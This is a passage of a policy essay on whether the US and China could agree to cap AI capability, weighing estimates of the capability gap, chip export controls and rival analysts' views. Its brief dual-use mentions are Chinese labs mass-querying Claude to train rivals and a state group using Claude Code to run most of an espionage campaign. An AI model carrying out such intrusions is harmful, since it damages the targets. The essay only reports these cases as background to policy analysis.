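| Slowdown combined with chip restrictions, 2026 | Yes | Condemned "fear-mongering", gave no answer on slowing down |
| Verifiable global pause, 2026 | Yes | Neither accepted nor refused |

China has agreed only to measures that leave its AI companies free to build whatever they can. But it has not had the chance to accept a cap that the United States was also willing to accept. Both proposals that would have limited capability came from the head of an American company, and the American president opposed them. China has signed equal bans on other weapons, which is a reason not to assume that it would refuse such a cap.

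The Chinese government has been far more definite about chips. It condemned technological monopolies in 2023 and protested against American restrictions in Geneva in 2024. It has never suggested that it would accept those restrictions in exchange for an agreement on safety.

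## Would a cap on AI freeze China's disadvantage or help it catch up?

A cap could do either. If American and Chinese companies had to stop where they are now, China would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted. If the cap were set at the level the best American models have already reached, Chinese companies could keep working until they caught up, while American companies waited. How long that took would depend on how far behind China is and how fast it moves, and the United States is trying to slow it down.

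### How far behind is China?

A common estimate is that China's best model can do roughly what the best American model could do eight months earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released in April, about eight months behind.

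The measured gap depends heavily on the test. By DeepSeek's own published results, the same model was only two months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public. DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent on competition mathematics problems, close to the 100 per cent of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78.

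For much of 2026 the gap between Chinese and American AI seemed to be closing. In April Stanford University's AI Index put the difference in performance at 2.7 per cent (Caixin Global, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (NDTV). In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models at one kind of programming. That week Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, placed Kimi K3 within three points of the top American model. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it well below the best models at hacking. In October China Daily's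 *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) still reported a record-low gap of about 3 per cent.

At the end of that month Artificial Analysis changed its tests, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. By early December the top American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Kimi ranked twelfth in the world, down from fourth under the old tests. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) thinks the new tests are fairer because they measure whether a model can work on hard problems by itself. Qi also suspects that the United States really is pulling away.

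The gap in computing power is much wider. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Chinese companies can use more than China produces, because they also buy American chips, smuggle them and rent access to them abroad.

### What different caps would do

Suppose that China is exactly eight months behind and, left alone, would advance as fast as the United States. To match today's best American model, it needs to make eight months' worth of progress. The time this takes is:

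months to draw level = months of progress needed ÷ pace compared with today's

China needs 8 ÷ 1 = 8 months to catch up at its present pace and 8 ÷ 0.5 = 16 months at half that pace. The table compares a few agreements with no agreement.

| Cap | China at its present pace | China at half its present pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays 8 months behind | 14 months behind after a year |
| Both stop today | Never draws level | Never draws level |
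| Both stop at today's American level | Draws level in 8 months | Draws level in 16 months |
| Both stop at the level the US will reach in six months | Draws level in 14 months | Draws level in 28 months |

A freeze would hurt China if Chinese companies are catching up, because it would take away their chance to close the gap. If they are falling further behind, it would stop the gap from growing. A Chinese official who believed *China Daily* in October would have had good reason to refuse a freeze, while one who believed Qi in December might have been tempted to accept one.

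If American companies slowed to half speed instead of stopping, and Chinese companies kept their current pace, China would draw level in 16 months. If both slowed to half speed, China's models would stay just as far below America's, and China would need 16 months to reach today's American level.

A limit on computing power could also preserve the gap. If the United States had fifty times as much as China and both had to cut by half, the United States would still have fifty times as much. This would be just as bad for the weaker side as a fixed ratio of warheads.

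A shared cap on the computing power used to train any one model would suit China better. It would restrict American companies first, since they have the most chips, while a Chinese company could concentrate its smaller supply on a single model. The advantage would then go to whoever got the most out of a given amount of computing, which Chinese developers have had to learn to do. One of them, Z.AI, says its GLM-5.4 matches models about three or four times its size. But Qi points out that American companies have been adopting such efficiency techniques too, and they would still have far more chips for experiments and for serving customers.

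Governments could also ban only one dangerous capability. If neither side has it, the ban applies equally to both. An example might be an AI system that designs its own successor without human direction, which, according to Qi, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have. Even so, the ban would probably constrain an American company first, because it is closer to building such a system.

If only one side has a capability, the terms of a cap matter a great deal. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. If a treaty banned new models with that skill but let Anthropic keep Mythos Preview, China would have the same complaint it made about the test ban in 1963.

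### How chip controls change the example

The half-speed case is realistic. On 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Chinese companies had been renting those chips to use Nvidia processors without importing them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects to need a year or more between major models, instead of six months, if it loses all overseas computing. That is one company's forecast, and the time between releases is only a rough measure of pace.

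American companies are also trying to stop Chinese ones from training on their models' answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Chinese organisations were using these answers in increasingly sophisticated ways to make up for the chips they lacked (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). According to Qi, Anthropic claimed in February that teams linked to three Chinese companies had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models through some 24,000 accounts. The companies have not confirmed the details.

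The countermeasures seem to work. Z.AI missed a planned November release of a much larger model, partly because of better safeguards against such copying, according to one of *The Business Times*' sources. The new chip rule could delay the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the two pressures arriving at the same time.

So China's pace depends partly on the country it is chasing. The example also assumes a constant American pace, which may be wrong. Qi cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably because the company uses AI heavily in its own research. If better models speed up work on the next ones, a lead in AI tends to grow. Qi accepts that nobody has yet shown a lasting difference in speed between the two countries.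 But if one appeared, China would fall further behind each month without a cap, and even a freeze might look acceptable to it.

### McGuire: China will refuse until it is losing

McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, ran US policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia. Writing before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he argued that China would see any limit on its AI capabilities as arms control and distrust it for the same reasons it distrusts nuclear limits. He cites Chinese military writers who call arms control a struggle, and notes that China has never had a Cuban missile crisis of its own.

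McGuire thinks China will not accept a meaningful limit while it believes it can catch up. Washington could let China catch up by relaxing export controls, wait for an AI disaster to frighten it, or apply "maximum pressure" by closing every loophole in the controls. McGuire recommends pressure, which he thinks could stretch the American lead to 18 or 24 months. If China were falling rapidly behind and feared American AI, he argues, it would see even modest limits on the United States as worth negotiating for.

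The arithmetic supports part of this, since a freeze is worth more to a country that is losing ground. But pressure would take time. If China's pace halved tomorrow, the lead over China would grow to 18 months only after 20 months, and to 24 months after 32.

The nuclear record also fits poorly with McGuire's argument. China refused limits when it was furthest behind, and accepted a test ban only after its warheads were good enough. The Soviet Union also agreed to limit its missiles when it had nearly caught up. If China followed the same pattern with AI, pressure would lead it to spend more on making its own chips and to put off negotiating until it had them.

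McGuire says nobody could verify an agreement with China today, yet he expects a weaker China to comply later because it would fear that superior American models would detect a breach. He doesn't explain how the models would do this.

In ABC News, Lizzi Lee asks what cooperation on safety means under chip controls, which is an even harder question for him. In the example, China would reach a cap set at today's American level in eight months, but chip controls would double the wait. If Washington could keep tightening them, China might never reach the cap. Such a cap would be like a limit on missiles with no limit on missile defences. China would therefore probably want some limit on export controls in return for a cap, but McGuire wants to keep that subject out of the talks.

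Other American analysts would talk to China without waiting for pressure to work. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called 2026 "a much better time than 2024" for AI diplomacy with China. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss slowing down together in September. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American effort to hold back Chinese companies is itself disrupting progress toward a global safety agreement.

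In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends a more modest course, "AI safety in parallel". Karson Elmgren, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the reasoning behind this kind of approach: two governments that read the same research may each adopt sensible rules without coordinating them. They would not have to trust each other to keep a treaty, but they also would not have promised to stop at any particular level.

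The November chip rule will test McGuire's theory. If he is right, Chinese officials should become more interested in limits as their companies fall behind.

### Dodge and Hochberg: China wants caps and will cheat

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg predict nearly the opposite. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they argue that China strongly favours AI arms control because it is behind in both models and chips and gains by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. They also expect China to cheat. They say American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not.

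*AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, another American think tank, raises similar concerns and supports them with history. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest programmes ever. Japan left the naval treaties in 1934, after the other members had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. R Street favours talking to China without signing any agreement.

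Dodge and Hochberg are right that some caps would help China. A cap at today's American level would let China catch up without cheating. After that, undetected cheating could put it ahead.

But China has done little to seek such a cap. Its governance plans contain no limit on capability, and in December its foreign ministry would not endorse a global pause. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, an article from May 2026, says Chinese diplomats have floated the idea of "pausing" AI development, but no formal proposal seems to have followed.

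The case for expecting China to cheat is also incomplete. Dodge and Hochberg's examples of broken arms agreements come from interwar Germany and the Soviet Union, while their evidence about China is mostly about trade. China stopped nuclear testing in 1996 although its scientists wanted more tests, and the United States has accused it of one secret test since then. That record is better than the Soviet Union's on biological weapons, but China could hide AI work much more easily than a nuclear explosion.

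Dodge and Hochberg think inspection would be almost impossible because inspectors cannot count computing time, trained models and engineers as they count missiles. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the paper containing this argument.) Yet they also want strict controls on chips, including rented ones and those already sold. If the United States could track chips closely enough to keep them from China, it could use much of the same information to check a ceiling on computing power. They admit that enforcement today has many gaps, which is a problem for both chip controls and a ceiling.

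McGuire, Dodge and Hochberg all recommend tighter export controls, although they disagree about what China wants. Their disagreement is smaller than it looks, because they have different caps in mind. McGuire is thinking of limits that would stop China from closing the gap with the United States, while Dodge and Hochberg are thinking of limits that would hold the United States back. China could consistently refuse a cap that froze its disadvantage and welcome one set at the American level, which would leave it room to catch up.

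### Zhao: distrust of a stronger partner

Tong Zhao, who attributes China's nuclear build-up to politics, expects distrust to hinder AI agreements too. He says in *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The unequal treaties of the nineteenth century have made officials wary of deals that might slow China's development or keep it in second place. According to the same article, some in China also suspect that requests for safety data are a trick to obtain Chinese technology.

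According to an article in China-US Focus, Western governments often expect rules and openness to build trust gradually, while Chinese officials more commonly think trust has to come before cooperation. Officials who think this way may turn down even a generous cap if they distrust whoever is offering it.

This reading explains why China would be suspicious of a cap better than it predicts that China would refuse one. China signed the test ban even though the treaty left it far behind the United States in test data. A cap at the American level would also avoid the outcome that Zhao says officials fear most, since China could still reach joint first place. China's distrust comes partly from history and partly from American leaders saying openly that they intend to stay ahead, so a change in chip policy might reduce it more than reassurance would.

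Some influential Chinese experts already want to cooperate. Xue Lan, the government adviser, told an audience at the US Capitol in April 2026, "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." He and Yi Zeng called for worldwide efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

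Chinese researchers are also paying more attention to AI's dangers. A column in Jewish World Review cites a report by the research group Concordia AI, which found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced models rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. The columnist concludes that China already takes the risks seriously, and that its officials need persuading that "AI safety is not another name for holding China back."

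### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

#### No known level is enough

A few warheads can be enough to deter a much stronger country, but nobody has identified a level of AI that would protect the weaker side in the same way. The side with the better model might find flaws in its rival's software and fix its own before the rival's weaker model could exploit them. Dodge and Hochberg say that the best answer to a sophisticated AI is a better one. Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told the *Wall Street Journal* in April, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over."

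Chinese experts tend to be less dramatic, and see AI more as a source of economic growth, like nuclear power, than as a weapon. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that if Beijing doubts it can control the most advanced models, it may concentrate on putting "good-enough AI" into machines, from barracks to factories. This is the closest parallel to minimum deterrence in the debate about AI. If China did settle for good-enough AI, a high cap would constrain it little.

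#### A cap on AI has a civilian cost

A country that gives up a warhead saves money and loses nothing its economy needs. But a limit on general AI capability would hold back medicine, software and industry, because the same model can help to design a protein and to deceive a bank's customers. China dropped its economic objection to the nuclear test ban, but the peaceful nuclear explosions it gave up had little proven value. AI is worth far more, so China would be much less likely to make a similar concession.

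#### Eight months is shorter than a negotiation

The test ban took 32 months to negotiate, a short time compared with the decades that China trailed in nuclear weapons. In AI, China trails the United States by eight months. If the two countries began talks today on a ceiling at the present American level and took equally long, Chinese companies at their present pace would pass it in the eighth month. By the time of signing, both countries would have to withdraw models that people were using. Negotiators could set a higher ceiling instead, but they would be limiting models that nobody had yet built or tested.

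#### Capability is hard to count

The United States and China would have trouble agreeing on the present level of American AI. A Chinese negotiator could cite tests that put DeepSeek two months behind, and an American could cite tests that put it eight months behind. Governments negotiating over nuclear weapons at least agree on what a warhead is, even if they argue about which ones a treaty should include. R Street says that AI has no equivalent of the tonnage that naval treaties limited. Computing power comes closest, but developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount, so a ceiling on it would allow more powerful models every year.

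#### Inspectors could learn trade secrets

The main danger of AI inspections is that they help a rival copy the technology, whereas nuclear inspections mainly risk helping an attacker. Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, notes that data for monitoring safety is hard to separate from data that helps in developing models. American companies have more methods worth stealing, so the United States may object to inspection at least as much as China. China has a separate reason to object, because a full list of its chips would probably show the United States which ones had got past American export controls.

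The two countries could agree to use the same safety tests and each keep its own results private. This would protect secrets, but neither would know whether the other had gone over a limit. Data centres could instead report their activity to an international body, as nuclear plants do to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That would be more convincing but much more intrusive.

AI would be easier to limit in one respect, because the United States and China together house about 90 per cent of the computing power used for the most advanced AI. An agreement between them would cover nearly all of it for now.

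### Could there be a no-first-use pledge for AI?

The closest parallel in AI is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear decisions. McGuire called it sensible but doubted that it could be repeated, because he could think of no other military activity in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. If Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting is right, the two countries have since gone somewhat further. *China Books Review* proposes applying the same principle to biological threats that AI makes worse.

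A closer match would be a promise not to be the first to use AI to attack the other side's computer networks, but it would come too late. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets, and had broken into a handful of them. A government could also break such a pledge repeatedly and deny it, because a hack, unlike a nuclear explosion, may go unnoticed, and the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible.

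The two countries might instead promise not to be the first to build something, such as an AI that improves itself without human control. China would give up little, because a country eight months behind is unlikely to get there first, while the United States would give up more. Each government would also want to know how close the other was to building the forbidden system, but neither could find out without the kind of inspection that both have reason to fear.
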